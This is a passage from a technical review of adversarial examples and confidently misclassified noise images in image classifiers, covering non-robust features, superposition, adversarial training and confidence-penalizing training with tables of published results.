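where xₙ are the training images, yₙ their labels and λₙ positive weights. The gradient of F is a weighted sum of the training images, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. An L2 attack on this boundary moves along that gradient, so every perturbation is a scaled copy of the same sum. It looks like noise, but it is a summary of the training set.

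The new network's decision then depends on two terms. The first comes from the noise images and their random labels, whose contributions mostly cancel. The second is a positive multiple of F(z), because every perturbation has the same form and its sign matches its label. With enough dimensions and noise images, the second term dominates, and with high probability the new network agrees with the original on any input that isn't too close to the boundary. The proof requires the number of dimensions to exceed the square of the number of noise images, so it allows at most 55 noise images at the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

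In an artificial test with 10,000 dimensions and 10,000 noise images, a network trained this way classified 99% of the original data correctly. Networks trained on noise without perturbations scored about 50%, which is chance. The original data were also random noise, with random labels, so they contained no class features. The original network could only have memorized its training set, and the perturbations carried that memorized information to the new network. This fits Wallace's reading. Learning from perturbations shows that they carry information about the network that produced them, but only a test on new photographs can show that this information includes useful features.

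Kumano and colleagues ran that test too, with deeper networks. The table gives results for L2 perturbations with random targets.

| Dataset | Perturbations on real images | Perturbations on noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 54.8% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 10.2% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on all three datasets. Networks trained on perturbed noise learned a little about digits and clothing and nothing about colour photographs, although networks trained on perturbed photographs learned a great deal. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise differs too much from photographs for features learned on one to work on the other. This is plausible because a network trained only on noise never has to pick out a pattern against a smooth sky or a dark background. Still, the most direct test of whether both failures use the same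 features found weak evidence for this on two simple datasets and none on CIFAR-10.

### Do both kinds of image fool other networks?

Two networks trained on the same data should learn many of the same useful features. Ilyas and colleagues use this to explain why adversarial examples transfer. They trained five network designs on the fixed-target dataset, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from this dataset, judged by accuracy on clean photographs.

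Fooling images should transfer between networks for the same reason. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns on one network and tested them on another, which had either a different design or the same design with different starting weights. The table includes GoogLeNet, a more accurate ImageNet network than AlexNet. The first two rows come from Goodfellow and colleagues and count only adversarial examples that fooled the maxout network.

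| Images and the network they were made on | Second network | Same wrong label | Same label, both at least 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, MNIST maxout network | Softmax regression | 54.6% | not given |
| Adversarial examples, MNIST maxout network | RBF network | 16.0% | not given |
| Evolved patterns, MNIST network | Same design | 46.0% | 27.3% |
| Evolved patterns, AlexNet | Same design | 64.4% | 6.1% |
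| Evolved patterns, GoogLeNet | AlexNet | 20.7% | not given |
| Evolved patterns, AlexNet | GoogLeNet | 17.3% | not given |

The higher agreement rates that support the linear account exclude images that the second network classified correctly, so the figures in the table are fairer for a comparison with fooling images. The comparison is still uneven, because an adversarial example contains a real digit that the second network could classify correctly, while a fooling pattern contains none.

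If two networks chose labels independently and evenly from a thousand classes, they would agree on 0.1% of images. Agreement of 17% to 21% across designs is therefore strong evidence of shared features. High confidence transfers much less well. Of the ImageNet patterns that kept their label, only about one in ten got at least 99% from both networks, and 96.6% got a higher score from the original network. Some decline is inevitable because the search picked images for their score on one network. The figures suggest that a fooling image combines features that many networks use with details that raise the score on only one.

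Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images to maximize the average confidence of three ImageNet networks, including GoogLeNet. After 4,000 generations, the average was at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, so each network gave those images at least 70% confidence. The median of the average confidence over all classes was 65.2%. Networks with different designs evidently share enough features for a single image to fool them all.

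### Bugs and shortcuts

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs adversarial examples that come from flaws in a particular classifier rather than from the data. These examples do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify clean images. Adversarial examples can therefore exist without non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that a network will stay vulnerable as long as useful non-robust features exist and training does not discourage their use.

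Nakkiran's result suggests a similar division among fooling images. About four fifths of the evolved patterns lost their label on a network with a different design. Some of these may depend on flaws in one network. But failure to transfer is weak evidence of this, because two networks can also weight the same real feature differently. Training one new network on fooling images that transfer and another on those that don't would help separate the two explanations.

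Li and colleagues object that non-robust features are useful only for the kind of training that produced them. They tried three methods that learn without labels: matching differently altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They trained networks by each method on images with only robust or only non-robust features, then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134, although the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 under supervised training. Adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs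 but poorly between training methods.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts. But each of their non-robust images also contained an unrelated photograph, with the feature added faintly. Training without labels does little to make a network pick out the faint part, so the feature could still predict the class even if the ratio is low. The poor transfer between training methods is better evidence for their conclusion. It implies that static evolved on a supervised classifier should rarely fool a network trained by filling in patches. CLIP, which learns from captions instead of class labels, has fooling images of its own, so changing the training method may replace one set of shortcuts with another.

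Li and colleagues also tested whether removing non-robust features from the data makes a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues had built a dataset from the features of an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on it gave some robustness. In one version of this experiment on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues measured 18.9% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with an L2 budget of 0.5. If non-robust features in the data were the only cause of vulnerability, filtering them out should have helped more, though the filtering may have been incomplete.

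People can recognize some of the shortcuts. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, made 2,700 perturbations for each of 200 ImageNet photographs, using 270 networks and ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph. A single perturbation looked like noise, but the average of all 2,700 showed outlines of the object. People who saw only the averages chose the right class out of 20 for 80.7% of them, compared with 5% expected from guessing. Averaging also made the attack stronger. When each pixel value was moved by 2% of its range, perturbations from one network reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 63.3%, and averaged perturbations reduced it to 13.2%.

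Most of these outlines were negatives of the object already in the photograph, so adding them weakened the evidence for the right class. A fooling image cannot work this way, because static contains no object to cancel. Menn and colleagues found that attacks towards a chosen class more often add features of that class. A search for a fooling image has to do the same.

### Features that interfere with one another

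A more recent account explains how unrelated features could combine to produce a wrong label. Networks seem able to represent more features than they have units by giving each feature its own direction in a layer's activity and letting the directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it works because most features are absent from any one image. When a few features are present, their overlaps cause small false signals for other features, which the network can learn to suppress with thresholds. But when many features are weakly present at once, the false signals can add up and exceed a threshold.

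Suppose 50 features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.1. Activating all 50 by 0.1 raises "cat" by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, five times as much as activating "cat" itself by 0.1. This is the same kind of sum as in the linear account, with features in place of pixels.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported that vulnerability in small artificial networks rises with the number of features per dimension, but left open how much this matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their small networks compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and are trained to reconstruct them. Making features rarer in the training data increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition and roughly halved the average overlap between features. Some arrangements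 of the features were more robust than others with a similar amount of superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also attributes adversarial vulnerability to this interference.

Nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, on versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet network. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust versions more accurately, as expected if those versions had less superposition. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average, and images attacked with PGD activated 351. Images attacked with FGSM activated only 128, so not every attack greatly increases the number of active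 features.

Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling experiment by saying that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. They do not discuss fooling images, but their account implies that an image could get a confident "cat" label without any cat feature in it, if it activates enough features that overlap with "cat". Such an image need not look like any part of a cat, which fits the fooling images that look like static better than it fits the evolved patterns. It should also activate unusually many features, as the PGD images did, and researchers could check this with an autoencoder. Transfer between networks would be harder to explain, because the second network would need similar overlaps as well as similar features.

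### Does plain noise carry features?

Nguyen and colleagues produced their images of static with a search, which could have assembled features piece by piece. But many networks also confidently label Gaussian noise, which involves no search. A random image contains any given pattern only by chance, so it is not obvious that features contribute to these labels.

Some evidence suggests that both failures exploit non-robust features. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method that has a network classify many noise images, then uses the labels to map the pixels that push it towards each class. To test the method, the researchers added a small x-shaped mark to the corner of half the zeros in MNIST and relabelled those zeros as ones. A network trained on these data learned to classify any marked zero as a one. The map computed from its labels for noise showed strong activity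 where the mark had been added, and otherwise resembled the map for a normal network. So the network's labels for noise depend partly on traces of features it learned from digits.

The example with a and b suggests why chance traces might be enough for near-certainty. In the data, b has a standard deviation of about 0.014. In noise spread evenly over a range of width 1, every value has a standard deviation of 0.29. If the noise is centred on zero, its b values are typically about 20 times as large as those in the data, and the score 2a + 200b typically has a magnitude of about 58. The classifier gives more than 99% confidence to about 95% of such inputs. A classifier that used only a would never reach 99% on this noise. Non-robust features are most vulnerable where the data vary little, but noise varies as much there as anywhere else, so the same weight on b can produce both failures.

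Real networks respond less strongly than the one in this example. Most of the static images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved for ImageNet got low confidence, even after a long search. The example also needs the score to keep growing when b is far larger than in any real image. Ilyas and colleagues' account does not explain that growth. The contrast with the RBF network suggests that it comes from the nearly linear response.

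Chance traces alone would also spread the labels fairly evenly over the classes, yet networks' labels for noise cluster in a few classes, such as frogs on CIFAR-10. A feature that every noise image shares would explain this better, perhaps a fine, irregular texture that the network treats as evidence for frogs. This texture might be a useful feature of real frog photographs, or noise might merely activate features that overlap with "frog". Measuring which internal features noise activates, and whether they predict "frog" on real photographs, would distinguish these explanations.

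## Why do adversarially trained models still label unrecognizable images confidently?

If steep responses or non-robust features cause both failures, training that discourages them should reduce both. Adversarial training discourages them and has made networks much harder to fool with small changes, but researchers have still found unrecognizable images that the trained networks label with near-certainty.

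### What the training objective covers

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimization problem:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image with label y, δ for a change to the image within the budget, and L for the loss. The inner maximization is an attack that searches for the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the attacked images. If the highest loss that any change within the budget can produce for an image is small enough, none of those changes can make the network mislabel it.

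Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. To look for stronger attacks than a single run might find, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, which suggests that gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find a change that raises the loss much further.

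The adversarial training objective only includes losses on images within ε of a training image. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 values can vary over at most 16/255 of its range. The region around one training image therefore fills at most about 10^−3,694 of the volume of all valid images, and the regions around all 50,000 training images together fill less than 10^−3,689 of it. Changing the network's output outside these regions would not change the value of the objective.

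The small volume of the regions that adversarial training covers overstates the problem, because the training also protects many new photographs that lie outside them. The network uses the same weights for every input, so lowering the loss near the training images also changes its response to static. But the objective doesn't penalize a confident label on static. The loss is computed only near the training images, where it falls as the right class becomes more probable. If an attack can still flip a label there, a less confident wrong answer gives a smaller loss, which may be one reason why robust networks are less confident about photographs.

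In the earlier example with the non-robust feature b, the most accurate classifier used the score 2a + 200b. It was right 92% of the time, but only about 7% of the time if an attacker could move each value by 0.04. Adversarial training minimizes the worst-case loss against this attacker, which for a linear classifier reduces the weight on b to zero and leaves the score 1.92a. Accuracy falls to 84% on clean inputs but rises to 83% under attack.

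Plain noise no longer gets a confident label either. If the noise is spread evenly over a range of width 1 centred on zero, the new score is at most 0.96, or 72% confidence. The original classifier gave most such inputs more than 99%. But the score still grows with a, and at a = 5, four standard deviations beyond the centre of class B, the confidence is 99.99%. The training set has almost no data there, so training does little to limit confidence. A search for a fooling input now has to go much farther and follow a feature that really separates the classes.

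### How robust are the trained networks?

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut a maxout network's error rate on FGSM images of digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its mean confidence in the remaining mistakes was 81.4%. But FGSM is a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD instead, and their networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried.

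RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, now lists their CIFAR-10 network at 44.04% robust accuracy for a budget of 8/255. The best network on the leaderboard, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, reaches 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images.

On ImageNet, the usual budget is 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 62.3% for a large transformer, Swin-L, on 1,000 validation images. Typical robust networks do less well. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed models from the leaderboard and found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% for 98 CIFAR-10 networks and 46.69% for 30 ImageNet networks. Even the best networks still have adversarial examples for a quarter or more of the test images, but that is a large improvement on ordinary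 networks, which have them for nearly every image.

### Searches that start from noise

Normally trained networks are still easy to fool with unrecognizable images. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) changed about 1% of the pixels in a black image and got a median confidence of 98% from ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network. It did not test adversarially trained networks, but two older studies did.

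*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* tests the networks that Mądry and colleagues had published, two adversarially trained and one ordinarily trained for each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The search started from weak Gaussian noise and took 100 steps of gradient ascent towards each class in turn, with no limit on distance from the noise except the valid pixel range. Every network reached 100% confidence for all ten classes.

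Adversarial training did change how some of the images looked. For one robust MNIST network, the search produced a 3, a 4 and a 7 that people could almost identify. The "ship" images for the robust CIFAR-10 networks had more blue near the corners, like water. Most of the other images still looked like noise.

The same study found a reason why protection on MNIST might not extend far. In the first layer of each robust network, 29 of the 32 filters were close to zero, and the other three each had a single nonzero weight. The layer had learned to scale each pixel and apply a threshold. Since most pixels in a digit are nearly black or white, a threshold can erase changes of up to 0.3, the training budget, without the network learning anything more about what a digit looks like. When the researchers added the same amount to every pixel, which mainly changes the background brightness, the robust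 networks did worse than undefended ones.

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, kept the same small limit on perturbation size and changed only the starting images. They chose a random target class for each image and counted the attack as successful if the network assigned the image that class. They tested two networks with adversarial training and two with provable training, which minimizes an upper bound on the worst loss within that limit instead of relying on an attack to find it.

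| Training method, dataset and budget | Success from the dataset's own images | Success from ImageNet photographs | Success from Gaussian noise | Mean confidence when noise succeeds | Success from noise, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 22.9% | 44.9% | 87.9% | 86% | 7.1% |
| Adversarial, MNIST, 0.3 | 1.5% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Provable, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 15.1% | 23.4% | 29.1% | 32% | 0% |
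| Provable, MNIST, 0.1 | 0.6% | 72.1% | 79.0% | 99% | none |

The attacks used the same perturbation budget each network was trained with, except on the provably trained CIFAR-10 network, where the budget was 8/255. In the last column, the attacks targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the unaltered noise.

Part of the gap between photographs and noise is expected, because an attack on a photograph has to overcome the evidence for the object in it, and noise contains no object. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 93% on test photographs it classified correctly, but 52% on unaltered noise. Still, changing the noise by 8 brightness levels was enough to produce a mean confidence of 86% in a randomly chosen class.

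The success rate was low for the least likely class, but probably much higher for the others. If the random targets were spread evenly over the nine available classes, one in nine was the least likely class, so the overall rate of 87.9% implies about 98% success for the other eight. The CIFAR-10 network would therefore usually classify noise as any class except the least likely one after a tiny change within the budget. On similar networks, the search without a distance limit reached all ten classes.

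The provably trained MNIST network helps to rule out the explanation that adversarial training fails on noise because PGD misses the worst changes during training. Provable training doesn't depend on finding those changes, yet the network gave 79.0% of the noise images the target label, with 99% mean confidence, while giving almost no digit the target label. The provably trained CIFAR-10 network had low confidence on noise, but this is weak evidence that it could distinguish noise from photographs, because it was also only 57% confident on the photographs it classified correctly, and its accuracy was 66.2%.

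### Ignoring changes that matter

Adversarial training might also make a network keep the same label when the object in the picture has changed. Researchers call this mistake excessive invariance. It is the opposite of the mistake in an adversarial example, where the network's label changes because of a difference that shouldn't affect it.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define both with the help of the label O(x) that people would give an image x, which may be "none". Let f(x) be the network's label, and let x* be a changed version of x within the budget. If x is correctly classified, the two mistakes are:

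- adversarial example: O(x*) = O(x), but f(x*) ≠ f(x)
- excessive invariance: O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) is not "none", but f(x*) = f(x)

A fooling image doesn't satisfy the second definition, because people would label it "none", but it is closely related to the examples that do. If a search gradually destroys the object in a photograph and the network keeps its confident label throughout, the result is a fooling image.

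Tramèr and colleagues took the idea of excessive invariance from Jacobsen and colleagues, who had looked for changes of any size that would alter the label people give but not the output of a chosen hidden layer. Such changes are common in networks with ordinary training, so adversarial training is not their only source.

To test robust networks, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits so that people would read them as different digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program slightly shifted and rotated training digits from other classes, found the closest one, and used it to alter the test digit within a limit on how much each pixel could change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatically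 altered digits and 88% of those altered by hand.

One of the tested networks was proven to keep the right label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. It gave 96% of the automatically altered digits their original label, but its labels matched people's on only about 60% of those digits (the paper gives both 60% and 63%) and on 12% of the digits altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right after any change of up to 0.4.

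Other robust networks also did worse than an undefended one. On the digits that people had relabelled at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. The samples are small, but the undefended network again agreed with people more often when the changes affected only a few pixels, 80% of the time against 56% for the adversarially trained one.

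The conflict arises because pixel distance is a poor measure of what people see, so no single training budget can include every change that preserves a digit and exclude every change that turns it into another. Suppose the smallest change that turns a particular 3 into a 5 has size r. If the budget is larger than r, training rewards the network for calling that 5 a 3. If the budget is smaller than r, training does not cover larger changes that leave the digit a 3, such as a shift to one side.

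A network that ignores such important changes still does well on new digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to overly robust features, which predict the label on the dataset but don't define the class. On MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. A change of 0.4 cannot push a black pixel above 0.5 or a white one below it, so an attacker cannot easily alter the count. But a classifier that relied on this count would also accept a random scatter of pixels as an 8 if enough of them were white. A network can therefore be fooled through robust features as well as non-robust ones, as the evolved "baseball" pattern with its red stitching suggested.

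The usual budgets for photographs, 4/255 and 8/255, are probably too small for the objective to require such mistakes often. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain print, and changes of 25/255 that reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10. But excessive invariance can extend beyond the training budget. Networks trained on MNIST at a budget of 0.2 did worse than an undefended network on digits altered by 0.3 or more, although robustness to ordinary attacks drops quickly beyond the training budget.

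### Following one label from photograph to photograph

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for excessive invariance in ImageNet networks. Jacobsen and colleagues had used special networks that can run backwards from output to image, but this method needs only the input gradient. It starts from a photograph of one class, such as a goose, and moves towards a photograph of another, such as a terrier, while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" high. Each step has four parts:

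1. Take the difference between the terrier photograph and the current image.
2. Subtract the part of the difference that lies along the input gradient of the loss for "goose". Moving along the remainder hardly changes the confidence.
3. Move a fraction of the way along the remainder.
4. Add a small, capped change that lowers the loss for "goose", to make up for any confidence lost because the function curves.

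The method stops if the confidence falls too far below its starting value. The final images usually look almost identical to the terrier photograph, but the network still labels them "goose".

A linear classifier shows why such paths are easy to find. Its score depends only on the image's position along one direction, so an image of 150,528 values can move in 150,527 perpendicular directions without changing the score. For this classifier, the path would end at the terrier photograph plus the smallest change that gives it the goose's score, which is an ordinary targeted attack on the terrier.

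Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore also measured confidence between the images. For each of about 1,000 photographs, they generated final images for five targets. They formed triangles with the starting photograph at one corner and two final images at the others, and measured confidence in the original class on 66 evenly spaced blends of the three. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small transformer. The robust versions were adversarially trained at 4/255.

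| Measurement | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, robust | DeiT-S, ordinary | DeiT-S, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the starting photograph | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Root-mean-square difference per pixel value between final image and target | 0.008 | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.046 |
| Mean confidence on the straight line from start to final image | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mean confidence over the triangle | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
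| Share of the triangle at most 0.1 below the starting confidence | 51% | 79% | 67% | 43% |

Adversarial training helped ResNet-50 by one measure, since the final image had to stay 3.6 times as far from the target photograph to keep the original label. Its difference of 0.029 per value corresponds to an L2 distance of about 11, compared with about 6 for a change that uses the whole budget of 4/255. The robust network can therefore resist most small changes to a photograph of a terrier and still label an image somewhat farther from it a goose.

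By the triangle measure, the robust ResNet-50 was much more invariant than the ordinary network. Its mean confidence fell only from 0.88 on the starting photograph to 0.83 over blends of three pictures, while the ordinary network's fell from 0.99 to 0.56. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial training makes the response more nearly linear. If a linear classifier with a softmax gives all three corners of a triangle at least 90% confidence for a class, it does the same for every point inside. The more linear response that helps against small changes may also make the network confident about images that lie between its confident regions.

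DeiT-S did not follow the same pattern. Its robust version was less confident over the triangles than its ordinary version, and its final images kept visible traces of the starting photograph. Two pairs of networks are too few to show which result is typical. The final images show that a network can assign a label confidently far beyond the small regions covered by training, but they are not fooling images, because people can see a terrier in them.

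### Recognizable images from robust networks

Other searches on robust networks produce images that people can recognize. Ilyas and colleagues found this when they searched for images whose hidden-layer values matched a photograph's. Tramèr and colleagues describe how Tsipras and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network robust to very small changes, and could blend one class into another in a way that made sense to people with changes of up to 32/255.

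Researchers say that adversarially trained networks have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that following the input gradient tends to add features people associate with the class. The effect is visible even in some of the failures that Balasubramanian and colleagues found. Their robust ResNet-50 labelled one picture of a meerkat as a terrier, and the picture contained faint traces of a terrier. Such traces were usually hard to see.

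Tramèr and colleagues also cite a result by Engstrom and colleagues that seems to conflict with excessive invariance. In robust networks, it is hard to find two images that people label differently but that produce nearly the same logits. The apparent conflict arises partly because Engstrom and colleagues compared all the logits, whereas the path from goose to terrier has to preserve only the probability of "goose". Matching all the logits leaves a search less freedom, so it is more likely to recreate the object. Gradient ascent from noise also has to control only one class's probability.

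A related test uses model metamers, which are images made to produce nearly the same internal response in a network as a given photograph, even if the two look different. Reznik and colleagues cite experiments on metamers by Feather and colleagues (2023) as evidence that adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision. But Feather and colleagues also found that people recognized a network's metamers about as well as other networks did, and that other networks tended to fail on the metamers people failed to recognize. This suggests that the original network ignores some differences that other networks do not.

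Searches with two networks expose such differences more directly. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier study by Golan and colleagues, who adjusted pixels until two networks confidently gave the same image different labels. People tended to agree with the robust network when only one was robust, but when both were, the images were often unrecognizable. Following a robust network's gradient may therefore lead to a recognizable image, but the network also confidently labels images that people cannot recognize.

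Reznik and colleagues repeated this kind of search on four robust ImageNet networks, using an image generator to keep the results looking like objects. They made 1,008 images that two networks labeled differently, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The networks' labels matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched each person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

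These four scores have to average about 50%, because the two networks always disagree and exactly one of them matches each answer. It is more informative that none of the four did better than the others. In a simulation where one network's predictions generated the human answers, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

Tests on 17 other robust networks avoid this problem because the search had not targeted them. These networks agreed with individual people on 67.3% of the images on average, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often. People could classify most of these images consistently, so most are not fooling images. But the results show that adversarial training leaves much of the class boundary in the wrong place away from the training images.

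### Why the results differ

Adversarial training makes a classifier's score change more gradually as the image changes. This can make the images found by a search from noise more recognizable, but it can also let a photograph keep its label through larger changes. Suppose the score must rise by 10 to go from complete uncertainty between two classes to near-certainty. If training makes the slope ten times gentler, a search from noise has to move ten times as far, and the larger changes are more likely to form visible features. But if the search starts from a photograph with a score of 10, the label also survives ten times as far in any direction that lowers the score.

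The choice of confidence threshold can make a network look easier or harder to fool. A low threshold lets a search stop while the image is still mostly noise. Sehwag and colleagues counted any image that got the target label, whatever its confidence, although their adversarially trained networks were usually quite confident. A high threshold makes the search run longer, but the extra steps need not produce an object. The search in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* reached 100% confidence and still found mostly noise. Because robust networks are less confident even on real photographs, their failure to reach a high threshold is weak evidence that they can tell static from photographs.

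The perturbation budget used in training affects which features a network can use. With a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, a network could resist perturbations with little more than a brightness threshold in its first layer. Photographs contain many intermediate brightness values, so a threshold would destroy much more of the information needed to classify them. Results from robust MNIST networks are therefore a poor guide to what a search for fooling images would produce on a robust CIFAR-10 or ImageNet network.

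Adversarially trained networks have also become more robust. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, about 30 percentage points below the best one on RobustBench. It may be harder to turn noise into an image that a network labels confidently if the network has learned more robust features, so the tests from 2018 and 2019 can't establish how current networks behave. Salvatore and colleagues provide a better comparison, with samples from 18 networks of increasing robustness.

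Stronger adversarial training within the same small perturbation budget still doesn't directly control the network's output on static. In a ReLU network, confidence also approaches 1 as an input moves farther and farther in almost any direction, however the network was trained. A training method can discourage confident labels on static within the valid pixel range by adding images from outside the data distribution to its objective and penalizing confidence on them.

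## Does training against one failure cure the other?

Training that penalizes confidence on images outside the classes also tests whether the two failures share a removable cause. If they do, removing that cause to fix one failure should also reduce the other, even without training on examples of the other.

### Training on noise and on fooling images

The simplest way to train against fooling images is to train on noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network that made no errors on unit Gaussian noise and lost no accuracy on digits, but noise altered by one gradient-sign step still fooled it. Ordinary training on noise therefore leaves networks sensitive to small changes in noise as well as in real images.

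They did not report how often FGSM fooled this network on digits, but they did run a related control, adding random noise to the training digits with the same maximum size as the attack. Without added noise, the network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. When the noise moved every pixel up or down by the full 0.25, the error rate was 86.2%. When each change was drawn at random from between −0.25 and 0.25, it was 90.4%. Random changes rarely point in a harmful direction, so this training included few changes like those FGSM makes.

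Nguyen and colleagues evolved images that fooled a network, added these fooling images to the training set as an extra class, trained a new network, and ran the evolutionary search again on that network. On MNIST they started with 6,000 fooling images and added 1,000 more in each round. After 15 rounds the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, but the search still found unrecognizable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

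On ImageNet, one round of retraining reduced the network's median confidence in the images the search found from 88.1% to 11.7%. It worked only when the extra class was much larger than the others, with 9,000 patterns against about 1,300 photographs in an ordinary class. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. When they gave the retrained network 70 recognizable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of image generator, it assigned 45 of them to the extra class. The network had learned to detect the generator's style, even in pictures of real things. Retraining protected against one way of making fooling images, but it may not have removed the cause of the confident labels.

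Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-Distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, also added an extra "dustbin" class. They trained it on ordinary images from other datasets, using printed letters for an MNIST network and photographs of unrelated objects for a CIFAR-10 network. This cut the success rate of adversarial examples made with a two-step version of FGSM from 91.9% to 37.4% on MNIST digits, and from 89.2% to 49.3% on CIFAR-10 photographs.

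Most of this benefit probably comes from rejecting attacked images. Abbasi and Gagné made FGSM images on a separate network and tested them on the MNIST networks. The dustbin network rejected 65.2% of them but labelled only 19.2% correctly, while the ordinary network labelled 35.1% correctly. A two-step attack is also weak, and Abbasi and Gagné note that more steps can raise the success rate. A later experiment with unrelated photographs and much stronger attacks found no protection.

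### Lowering confidence around noise

Hein and colleagues compared two ways of training on noise that differ in a single step. They made the noise from random pixels or from training images with shuffled pixels, then blurred it and restored its contrast, so that it had larger light and dark patches than plain static. Half the images in every training batch were noise. CEDA (confidence-enhancing data augmentation) penalizes confidence on each noise image z. ACET (adversarial confidence-enhanced training) first searches the neighbourhood of z for the image u with the highest confidence, and penalizes confidence there:

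average of L(x, y) over the data + λ · E[ max_{‖u − z‖∞ ≤ ε} max_k log p(k | u) ]

The first term is the usual loss on labelled images. The second is lowest when all K classes get a probability of 1/K. CEDA uses the same formula with u fixed at z. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1 and ε to 0.3, which lets each pixel value move by up to 76 brightness levels.

The table gives the mean confidence of networks trained on four datasets. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. "Optimized noise" is found by searching around noise images, changing each pixel value by up to 0.3. The adversarial examples have a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets. For CIFAR-10, 0.1 is about three times the usual budget.

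| Dataset and training | Test images | Noise | Optimized noise | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100% | 99.9% |
| MNIST, CEDA | 98.7% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 98.7% |
| MNIST, ACET | 98.6% | 10.0% | 16.2% | 85.4% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN, CEDA | 97.7% | 10.0% | 94.6% | 99.5% |
| SVHN, ACET | 97.8% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 36.9% |
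| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, CEDA | 94.6% | 10.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ACET | 94.8% | 10.0% | 11.2% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100, CEDA | 73.4% | 1.0% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ACET | 72.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 86.3% |

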